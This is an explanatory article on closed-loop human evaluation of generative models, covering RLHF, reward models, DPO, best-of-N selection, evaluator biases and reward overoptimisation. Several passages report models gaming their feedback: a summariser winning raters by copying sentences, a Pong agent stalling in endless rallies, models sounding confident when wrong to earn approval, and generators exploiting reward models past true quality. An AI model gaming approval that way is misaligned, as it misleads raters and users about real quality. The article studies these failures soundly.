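# Closed-Loop Human Evaluation of Generative Models

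## What it means to close the loop between evaluation and generation

In closed-loop human evaluation, people judge what a generative model (the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and tools that draft interfaces) produces, and developers use those judgements to change the model or what it produces next. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version September 2026) describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training, the stage in which companies finish a language model. The other parts include training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. RLHF deals mostly with what such checks miss, such as style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

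The generator is the model being evaluated, which reinforcement learning papers call a policy. An evaluator is any person who judges its outputs, whether a paid rater, an expert or an ordinary user. Evaluation is open-loop when the results are only reported, and closed-loop when they change the generator or its next outputs, much as a thermostat uses temperature readings to control the heating.

The same human judgement can be used to evaluate a model's output or to improve it, with no change to the rater's task. Researchers in machine translation have long asked people to rate translations on a continuous scale, only to evaluate them. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, describes later groups that used such ratings to train rating models and to improve the translations themselves.

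### One round

A generator that summarises news articles produces text by sampling, so a developer can ask it for two different summaries of the same article. An evaluator reads both and clicks on the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes such a click as a raw measurement, which someone has to translate into a form that can update a model. In RLHF, the click first updates a reward model, which predicts how an evaluator would score an output. The reward model then guides changes to the generator, and the changed generator writes the next summaries for the evaluators.

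*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of this loop with agents that people asked to build towers of objects. In each round, the researchers deployed an agent, collected feedback on its behaviour, updated the reward model and trained a new agent.

A round can change the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which is retraining. It can instead leave the weights alone and change the prompt, the context, the search or the selection of outputs, which is steering. In either case, the loop has closed if an output that nobody has yet judged would come out differently had the evaluators judged the other way.

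### Approval steps and automated judges

A hospital might use a language model to draft letters to patients and have a doctor approve each one. If five drafts in a hundred contain a serious mistake and the doctor catches all five, no bad letter is sent. But about five of the next hundred drafts will also contain a serious mistake, because the doctor's judgement of each draft affects only that draft and doesn't change the model.

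*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this kind of filtering, discarding an unacceptable sample and drawing another, as the simplest way to make a model look better without training it. Patients do receive better letters than the raw model would have sent, so people easily mistake an approval step for a closed loop. It becomes one if the hospital retrains the model on the rejected drafts or adds a line to the prompt about a recurring mistake.

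A loop can also close without human raters. Betti (2026) builds what the doctoral thesis *Active Evaluation for Generative AI* calls a closed loop for image generation. One program monitors an image as it forms and stops generation early if the result is likely to misrepresent the prompt. Another splits the prompt into separate visual concepts and checks the image for each. Because both evaluators are automated, the loop's errors are those of the checking programs, and no rater's taste enters when an image is judged.

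RLHF blurs this boundary, because it also leaves most of the judging to a machine. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected up to 60,000 human choices for a summariser, then trained it on two million outputs scored by a reward model. The loop still counts as human evaluation, since the reward model learned to score from people's choices. But the further the generator moves from the outputs people saw, the more those scores are the reward model's extrapolation.

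### Two hard cases

A user who keeps regenerating an image from the same prompt until satisfied is only approving or rejecting results, which does not close the loop. Each attempt starts from fresh random noise, so the user's dislike of one image leads to another but has no influence on what it looks like. If the user rewords the prompt after a bad image, that judgement shapes the next one and the loop closes for that session.

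Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application that recorded users' choices between generated images. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. The team collected more than half a million picks and used them to train a scoring model called PickScore. When PickScore chose the best of several candidate images, raters preferred its choice to the ordinary output of the same image model 71.4% of the time.

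Others have since used the data for training and steering. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to train an image generator, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) steers generation by fitting a separate reward to the recorded picks of each of 631 users. Whether a judgement belongs to a closed loop therefore depends on what people later do with the record. A click that changed nothing when the user made it can close a loop three years later, possibly around a different generator from the one that made the image.

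The second case is harder to classify. A team reads that evaluators rated its chatbot poorly at explaining arithmetic and decides to buy more mathematical training data. Under the test above, this is a closed loop, because a better score would have led to a different next model. But by that standard nearly all evaluation is closed-loop, since few people pay for ratings they intend to ignore, and the term no longer usefully distinguishes one kind of evaluation from another.

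It seems better to also require that the judgements reach the generator through a set procedure, without someone deciding each time how to use them. The arithmetic team learned only one number from its raters and decided everything else itself. If the raters preferred long answers, very little of that preference could reach the generator. This is open-loop evaluation, although the little information that does get through can matter if the team reuses the same test often enough.

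*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a practice that closes the loop by selecting among whole models. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. Developers could submit several variants of a model privately, look at the scores and publish only the best. They keep the top scorer without interpreting the results, so the votes directly determine which variant the public gets. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, that is the difference between winning half the votes and winning about 57% of them.

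### From judgements to updates

The most direct way to use a judgement is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator to imitate chosen outputs. The training loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the generator assigns to the example y given its prompt. Raising a good answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.2 lowers the loss from 3.9 to 1.6. The examples can be answers that people wrote or outputs of the generator that people rated highly. OpenAI trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on both. Fernandes and colleagues note that this method discards poorly rated outputs, even though they also carry information.

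A pairwise comparison keeps both. The evaluator sees outputs A and B and says which is better, with no need to put a number on either. To get numbers out of such choices, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each output a hidden score r and assumes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference in scores matters. If A scores one point more than B, evaluators should choose A about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points about 88%. It also works in reverse: if 73 evaluators in 100 choose A, the estimated lead is log(73/27), or about one point. Chess ratings follow the same logic, with the gap between two players giving the odds of the game.

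A reward model extends this to outputs that nobody has compared. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. Training makes the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the model, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. If the model scores a winner at 0.2 and the loser at 0.7, it gives the actual choice a probability of 38%, and the update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The training target is evaluators' approval. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that approval can differ from quality, and that a generator can come to exploit the difference.

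With a reward model in hand, one could train the generator to score as high as possible and stop there. Korbak and colleagues explain why this fails even if the reward model is perfect: the optimum under reward alone is a generator that produces its single top-scoring output every time. RLHF therefore charges for movement away from the starting model. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀),

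where p is the new generator, p₀ the starting one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over outputs of the new generator, of log(p(y)/p₀(y)). The divergence is zero when the two generators agree and grows as they part. A larger β means less movement, and 1/β is a natural measure of the optimisation pressure.

Suppose the summariser mentions a date in 20% of its summaries, the reward model scores a summary 1 if it has a date and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. An unchanged generator gets an average reward of 0.20 with no penalty. Always including a date raises the reward to 1 but adds a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The total is highest, at 0.30, when about 40% of summaries include a date.

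There is no need to search for that optimum, because the solution has a closed form:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, dated summaries get a weight of 0.2 × e = 0.54 and undated ones keep 0.8, so the dated share is 0.54/1.34, or 40%. With β at 0.5 the share is 65%, and with β at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. The reward model is the same in all three cases; only the pressure has changed.

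*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof. Rearranging the objective gives β log Z minus β times the divergence between the generator and the formula's distribution. The first term is constant, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the two distributions are the same. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

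In practice, training only approaches this solution. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimum for a test task with a known reward. Their generator was still well short of it after two million outputs, though longer training closed most of the gap. They relied on the penalty not only to preserve variety but also to keep the generator near the outputs on which the reward model was reliable. In tasks where evaluators judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

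Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible output. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels when they are subtracted. The generator's probabilities can then replace the reward model, and training adjusts them directly to make the evaluators' choices likely. With β at 0.5, each output in a pair has an implied 50% chance of being preferred before training. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the winner's implied chance becomes two in three. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the usual reinforcement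 learning. It uses the same clicks and keeps the KL penalty through the ratios to p₀.

Best-of-N selection draws N outputs from the generator, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a simple example in which a good and a bad output are equally likely. The selected output is then good with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, or 94% for N = 4.

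Best-of-N selection moves the outputs away from the starting distribution, as training does. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. For N = 4 the limit is 0.64, while the actual divergence in the two-output example is 0.46. Best-of-N is steering as long as the weights stay fixed, but it becomes retraining when developers fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2.

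### Origins

Later methods still follow the outline of the early papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People compared clips of one or two seconds, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the reward model's predictions, with all three processes running at once. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Results were much worse when the team collected feedback only at the start of training. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

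Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models two years later, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic retrained their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and sent the new versions back to the raters. To check that the gain did not come merely from having more data, they trained two models on equally large sets of comparisons. Raters clearly preferred the one whose set included judgements of the newer models.

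The 2019 summariser is a less reassuring precedent. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. It achieved this largely by copying whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters judged accuracy by checking whether a sentence appeared in the article, which is much quicker than checking whether it is true.

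Yet the copied summaries were more accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that had learned by imitating human-written ones. One run of the loop had made the generator more truthful, but it had also turned what was probably a habit of its raters into its main way of writing. Casper and colleagues warn that models can amplify raters' biases during training in the same way on a larger scale. This raises the question of when feeding people's judgements back to a model improves it and when it amplifies their errors.

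## What evaluators report, and how their reports err

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checkout page on which shoppers struggle to find the total cost. A designer could report this problem in several ways, and what the generator can learn depends a good deal on which of them the developers provide.

### Forms of feedback

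The designer might rate the page two out of five. The rating shows how bad the page is but not that the price is the problem, and designers who find the page equally bad may rate it differently. Casper and colleagues add that people find it harder to rate an output than to compare two, and that their ratings vary with the order in which they see the outputs.

Developers can learn the reasons for a rating by splitting it into a checklist. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to answer each task at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored answers against an expert-written checklist on some tasks and chose between two answers on others. Their choices favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist scores. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared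 with 4.7 for checklist scoring. On individual checklist items, about three-quarters of the comparisons ended in a tie.

Results like these help explain the popularity of pairwise choices. But a choice records which output was better, not why. If the designer prefers the checkout page to another for its colours, the record is the same as if the layout had been the reason. The reward model has to infer the reasons from many such records, and it will partly reward any feature that tends to accompany good outputs. A choice also can't record that both pages are bad. For such cases, Wu and colleagues told designers to pick the page that would be easier to repair into a good one.

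One easy improvement is to have evaluators write down their reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices, includes a justification for each choice, limited to one or two sentences and averaging 215 characters. The researchers could search these justifications for words such as "accurate" to see how often evaluators mentioned correctness. An earlier version of the dataset had no length limit, and its justifications were more than twice as long.

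A written critique ("the total is hard to find") identifies a flaw without needing a second page for comparison, but it doesn't specify a fix, and someone has to translate it into an update. The designer can also draw a box around the total to show the generator where the problem is. If the designer edits the page, enlarging the total and moving it up, the generator gets an example it might never have produced. But an edit gives only one of several possible fixes, with no explanation. Casper and colleagues point out that corrections also take effort and depend on the evaluator's skill.

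Companies also learn from what users do. Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which people give deliberately, from implicit feedback, which a system has to infer. A thumbs-up is explicit but crude feedback. Developers can treat a request to regenerate an answer as an implicit vote against the first one, though the user may only have been curious. Behavioural data is easy to collect and comes from real use, but it depends on more than the output. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that slow answers may lose votes whatever their content. Similarly, a shopper who abandons the checkout page may have seen the total clearly and found it too high.

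### Designers and generated interfaces

Wu and colleagues at Apple compared four of these forms in a study of 21 designers at the company, who had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes with a tool for each form. With one tool, designers chose between two pages, and with another they wrote comments. With the third, which the researchers call sketching, they marked parts of the page and attached a comment to each mark. The fourth was an ordinary design program, which they used to edit the page. All the pages came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For each description of a page, the team had generated 32 versions and kept the eight that an automated evaluator scored highest, so designers rarely saw an obviously bad one.

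The team converted all the feedback into training pairs, each with a better and a worse page. Choices already had this form. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's remarks, and the rewritten page counted as the better one. With sketches, the model's input also identified the piece of code each mark referred to. For edits, the designer's version counted as better than the original.

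Six members of the research team then picked the page they preferred from each pair in a sample, without knowing which page was supposed to be better. The team trained a reward model on each set of pairs. For each of about 11,600 new descriptions, the generator produced 32 pages and the reward model scored them. The team then used a method similar to DPO to train the generator to favour the top-scoring page over a random alternative. Finally, six team members judged the resulting generators against each other in 405 blind comparisons.

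| Form of feedback | Annotations collected | Researchers agreed on the better page | Generator after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all, below the untrained model |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No real gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the untrained model |

Sketches did better than edits, probably because the designers produced nearly three times as many. The reward model trained on those 181 sketches also improved two other Qwen models, and the judges preferred the stronger model's pages to those of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

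The agreement figures probably exaggerate the difference between the methods. Choices compared two fairly good pages from the same generator, while edits compared a page with a professional's deliberate improvement of it. Observers would agree more often about the edits even if designers had chosen just as carefully. The research team also supplied the judges both times, so the best generators may have succeeded partly because their feedback happened to match the team's taste. With about 27 comparisons for each pair of generators, the ranking of sketches and edits is uncertain.

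Still, more than a thousand choices by professional designers did not improve the generator, and the 49.2% agreement is about what coin tosses would produce. Either the designers chose more or less at random, or they and the researchers wanted different things.

### Noise, bias and disagreement

Evaluator noise is random error, such as a tired designer clicking on the wrong page. Evaluator bias is systematic error that pushes judgements in the same direction, as when an evaluator assumes that longer answers are more accurate. Honest disagreement is not an error. Two careful designers may differ because one wants a calm layout and the other wants everything in view.

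A split vote can mean that evaluators are unsure or that they firmly disagree, and the vote alone doesn't show which. Suppose 60% of evaluators choose page A over page B. They might all be unsure, each picking A with a probability of 60%, or 60% might firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In either case, two evaluators picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same evaluators again later separates the two cases, because unsure evaluators will repeat their choice only 52% of the time and firm ones always will.

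Detecting an evaluator's bias requires an outside standard, such as a check of whether the answer was true, or a pair of answers that differ only in the trait suspected of causing the bias. Asking the evaluator to judge the same answer again does not reveal bias, because a biased evaluator can be perfectly consistent.

Collecting more labels reduces noise, but correcting bias requires changing the task, the evaluators or how developers use the labels. Honest disagreement is not an error to correct, so developers have to decide whose wishes the generator should follow, or build one that can follow different people's wishes.

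Collecting more labels doesn't remove evaluators' bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is more flattering and 55% of evaluators prefer it. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 labels it is about 5 percentage points, so the result is hard to tell from an even split. With 10,000 labels it is about 0.5 points, and the preference is clearly distinguishable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should then score the flattering answer higher by log(55/45), or 0.20. With more labels, the reward model learns this bias more exactly, and later training can enlarge it.

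Ten thousand labels can also contain less information than the formula implies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200 that each share an employer and working conditions. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, to the equivalent of about 48 independent people. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work. Whatever its value, the correlation makes the estimate less precise without moving the average, so a shared bias remains.

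### Measured biases

Researchers have measured evaluators' preference for longer answers more often than any other bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, evaluators favoured the longer one by 2.7 to 1, excluding ties. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The two findings are compatible because an average over all pairs includes many in which the lengths barely differ. Among languages, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found the preference strongest in Hindi, where people favoured the longer answer for relevance 85.6% of the time.

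It is hard to say how much of this is error, because longer answers often contain more. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons of legal answers, the better answer was usually longer. For 300 comparisons, they regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. They don't attribute all of that 66% to bias, since careful legal work may take more words.

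*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators' choices with their own ratings. On a platform with more than 700 clinicians, each evaluator chose between two answers to a medical question and rated both for safety. In about 5,000 comparisons with full ratings, the chosen answer was rated no more harmless than the rejected one 46% of the time and no more accurate 39% of the time. Preferred answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

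These numbers are less alarming than they look, because many pairs will tie on a five-point scale, and clinicians chose the answer they themselves rated less harmless only 4% of the time and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. Clarity and completeness also matter in medical advice. But Elhassan and colleagues are right that a clinician's vote often contains no information about safety. Collecting more votes would make the ranking of the models' popularity more precise without making it a safety ranking.

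Evaluators also seem to like familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology, for instance that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, assigns to an answer. They write the reward as

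r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y),

up to a constant for each prompt. Here r_true is the real usefulness of answer y and p₀(y) is its probability under the base model. If α is positive, evaluators reward typical wording for its own sake.

The paper estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that human raters had scored as equally correct, by comparing which answer in each pair was rated more helpful. The result was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. By its estimate, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time.

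That is a large effect for a trait that few evaluators would mention as a reason. But part of α is probably good judgement, because equally correct responses can differ in quality. Base models also give low probabilities to clumsy or incoherent sentences, which evaluators are right to mark down.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, show how misleading such correlations can be. They took 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers often use to train reward models. When only one of the answers used a structured format such as a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. (Some of these preferences may not be human, as *Verbalized Sampling* describes the collection's labels as hybrid.)

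The team then had a language model rewrite answers so that the two in a pair differed mainly in one trait, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per trait. Across five traits, including length, vagueness and flattery, evaluators now slightly preferred the answer with less of the trait, with an average correlation of −0.12. Reward models trained on the collection still scored answers higher when they had more of the trait, with an average correlation of +0.36. Evaluators may have chosen many of the original answers for their content, while the reward models learned to reward the format.

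People in this experiment split about evenly on flattery, so they showed no sign of the 55% in the example above. However, they were reading flattery of somebody else's opinion, and users may judge differently when the flattery is of their own. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

The evidence on assertiveness is older and less exact. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better feedback, but gave no figure. They also cite a 2022 study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. If evaluators miss that many errors, a confident tone could often influence their judgments.

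Judgements may also depend on the evaluator's state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, could come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose this affects 20% of judgements and makes such an answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in each. The overall preference for it would then rise by 3 points. If it rose from 50% to 53%, the difference in reward would change by 0.12.

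The idea that strain shifts evaluators' preferences is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Companies with detailed records could check whether preferences drift during a work session or after a run of upsetting prompts. If preferences stay stable after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis becomes much less plausible.

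### Who the evaluators are

Some biases enter when a company decides which evaluators to hire. Casper and colleagues compiled two companies' 2022 disclosures about their evaluators. About half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic started with a pool that was 82% white and hired a group that was 68% white. Studies from the same period found that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, though Casper and colleagues consider the exact cause unclear.

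OpenAI also selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also excludes careful people who see things differently. In three early RLHF projects, agreement among evaluators, or between evaluators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* sided with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time. If some of the remaining third is honest disagreement, screening for agreement hides it and makes opinions look more uniform than they are.

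González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue for a more diverse pool of evaluators. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they claim that people often notice the blind spots in one point of view only when they contrast it with another. On this view, individual evaluators needn't be balanced, because a mix of people with clear and differing positions can provide the balance.

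A diverse pool of evaluators seems to help when their errors point in different directions, as with opposite political leanings. It won't help with biases that nearly everyone shares, which may include the taste for familiar wording. It also helps only if developers preserve its diversity when they combine the judgements, and using a single reward model tends to remove it.

### One reward model or several

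Suppose 70% of a chatbot's evaluators like detailed answers and choose them over brief ones nine times out of ten, while the other 30% like brief answers and choose those nine times out of ten. The detailed answer then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons, so a single reward model will score it higher by log(66/34), or 0.66. The right difference is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. The pooled reward understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority. More labels won't change this, because 66% is the correct average of the two groups.

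Pooled comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Casper and colleagues give the example of an option A that is always worth 1 to an evaluator, and an option B that is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If a recipe generator adds allergen warnings, the 60% of readers without allergies may find them slightly annoying and vote them down, even though the warnings matter a great deal to the other 40%.

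Casper and colleagues call a single reward for a diverse society a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because it treats differences between people as noise and lets the majority win. This is the main argument for separate reward models for groups or individuals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in which models that preserved individual evaluators' perspectives outperformed majority votes on subjective tasks.

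Pooling users' choices helps when each user provides little data. With 20 choices from one user, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, too large to detect anything but strong tastes. Pooling also makes sense where there is a right answer. Whether a dose of medicine is dangerous does not depend on the user's preferences, so disagreement about it is mostly error, which a larger pool can reduce.

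A personal reward model also learns a person's biases as well as their wishes. If someone picks the flattering answer nine times out of ten, their reward model would score it 2.2 points higher than the alternative, compared with 0.20 points for a model trained on the pool, where 55% preferred it. In this way, pooling protects people from their own biases, at least those that others don't share.

It therefore seems best to pool judgements of accuracy and safety, and to separate those of style and taste where there is enough data. Many judgements will be hard to place in either group. Bluntness in medical advice, for example, is partly a matter of taste, but it can also affect whether a patient understands the danger.

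Either approach works better if developers record who made each judgement. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can recover a mixture of different rewards from pairwise choices without further context. *BA-DPO* keeps each of the four judgements on a comparison as a separate training example, so a model can learn how individual evaluators differ. Many datasets keep only the winning answer or omit evaluators' identities. With those datasets, a 60–40 split could mean that everyone was unsure or that two groups firmly disagreed, and developers can no longer find out which.

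## Retraining the model in repeated rounds of feedback

Even a complete record of judgements covers only outputs the generator produced before training. Suppose evaluators compare summaries of 30 to 80 words, and the longer one usually wins because it leaves out less. The reward model learns to score longer summaries higher. Training then makes the generator's summaries longer until they reach 300 words, a length nobody has judged. Evaluators would find them bloated, but the reward model extends the pattern in its data and gives them its highest scores.

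Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding out when quality starts to fall requires judging outputs at many stages of training, which is expensive with human evaluators. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised a generator against those models and checked the results with the gold model.

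The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score went on rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and by d = 12 almost all of the gain has gone. A developer who sees only the reward model's score gets no sign of the peak. Best-of-N selection produced a similar curve. The team fitted its formula to results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

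Random error in the reward model's scores would not produce such a fall. If noise and real quality have equal variance, about half of any apparent gain is still real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data, like the 300-word summaries above. They had seen the same problem in other experiments, where optimised generators wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

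A developer could try to fix this within a single round. In these experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It kept the generator closer to its starting point but did not improve its quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that, like DPO, train directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

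Collecting more judgements of the same generator's outputs improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people to judge them. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. In their theory, the divergence that the data can support grows with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 to it. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels. But all the comparisons came from one fixed generator, and they leave open what happens when developers choose new comparisons as they go.

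### Going back to the evaluators

The alternative is to show evaluators what the generator produces after training. Iterated RLHF does this by repeating the following steps:

1. Sample two answers from the current generator for each prompt in a set.
2. Ask evaluators which answer in each pair is better.
3. Combine these judgements with all, some or none of those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined judgements.
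5. Use the new reward model alone, or combine it with earlier ones.
6. Choose a version of the generator to start from, and train it to score well on the resulting reward, with a KL penalty.
7. Return to step 1 with the new generator.

Gao and colleagues calculated the final quality that retraining should reach if every round restarted the curve above. In the example, a single round of d = 9 goes well past the peak and ends at 1.1, while two rounds of 4.5 bring the final quality to 3.6. In general, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final quality, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

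In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop with a generator of 410 million parameters and a reward model of seven billion parameters in place of human evaluators. In each round, this simulated evaluator judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a reward model of 70 million parameters on its judgments. They set β at only 0.0001, which left the generator free to change a lot. They ran four rounds with each method and used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. During training, they regularly tested the generator on 2,000 instructions not used in its training.

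#### Which judgements to train on

The team tried training each reward model on the latest round's judgements, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. At divergences beyond about 200, the first-round generator's gold score fell sharply below zero, but by the fourth round all three methods kept it positive.

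Pooling has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because by the fourth round its reward model has trained on four times as many judgements as the others. A cleaner test of fresh judgements compares the first and fourth rounds of the method that used only the latest ones. Both reward models learned from 1,000 instructions, yet the later one led to much better results at high divergence. Bai and colleagues' comparison of equally large datasets also suggested that fresh judgements help.

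The size of the improvement may not carry over to larger projects. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used different models, so the threshold may differ, but their first reward model probably had too little data to be a strong baseline. Some of the later rounds' gain from pooling could come just from reaching a reasonable amount of data.

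#### Whether to keep old reward models

A developer who has trained several reward models can use them as an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this within a single round in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same judgements, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data, and compared three ways to combine the models' scores.

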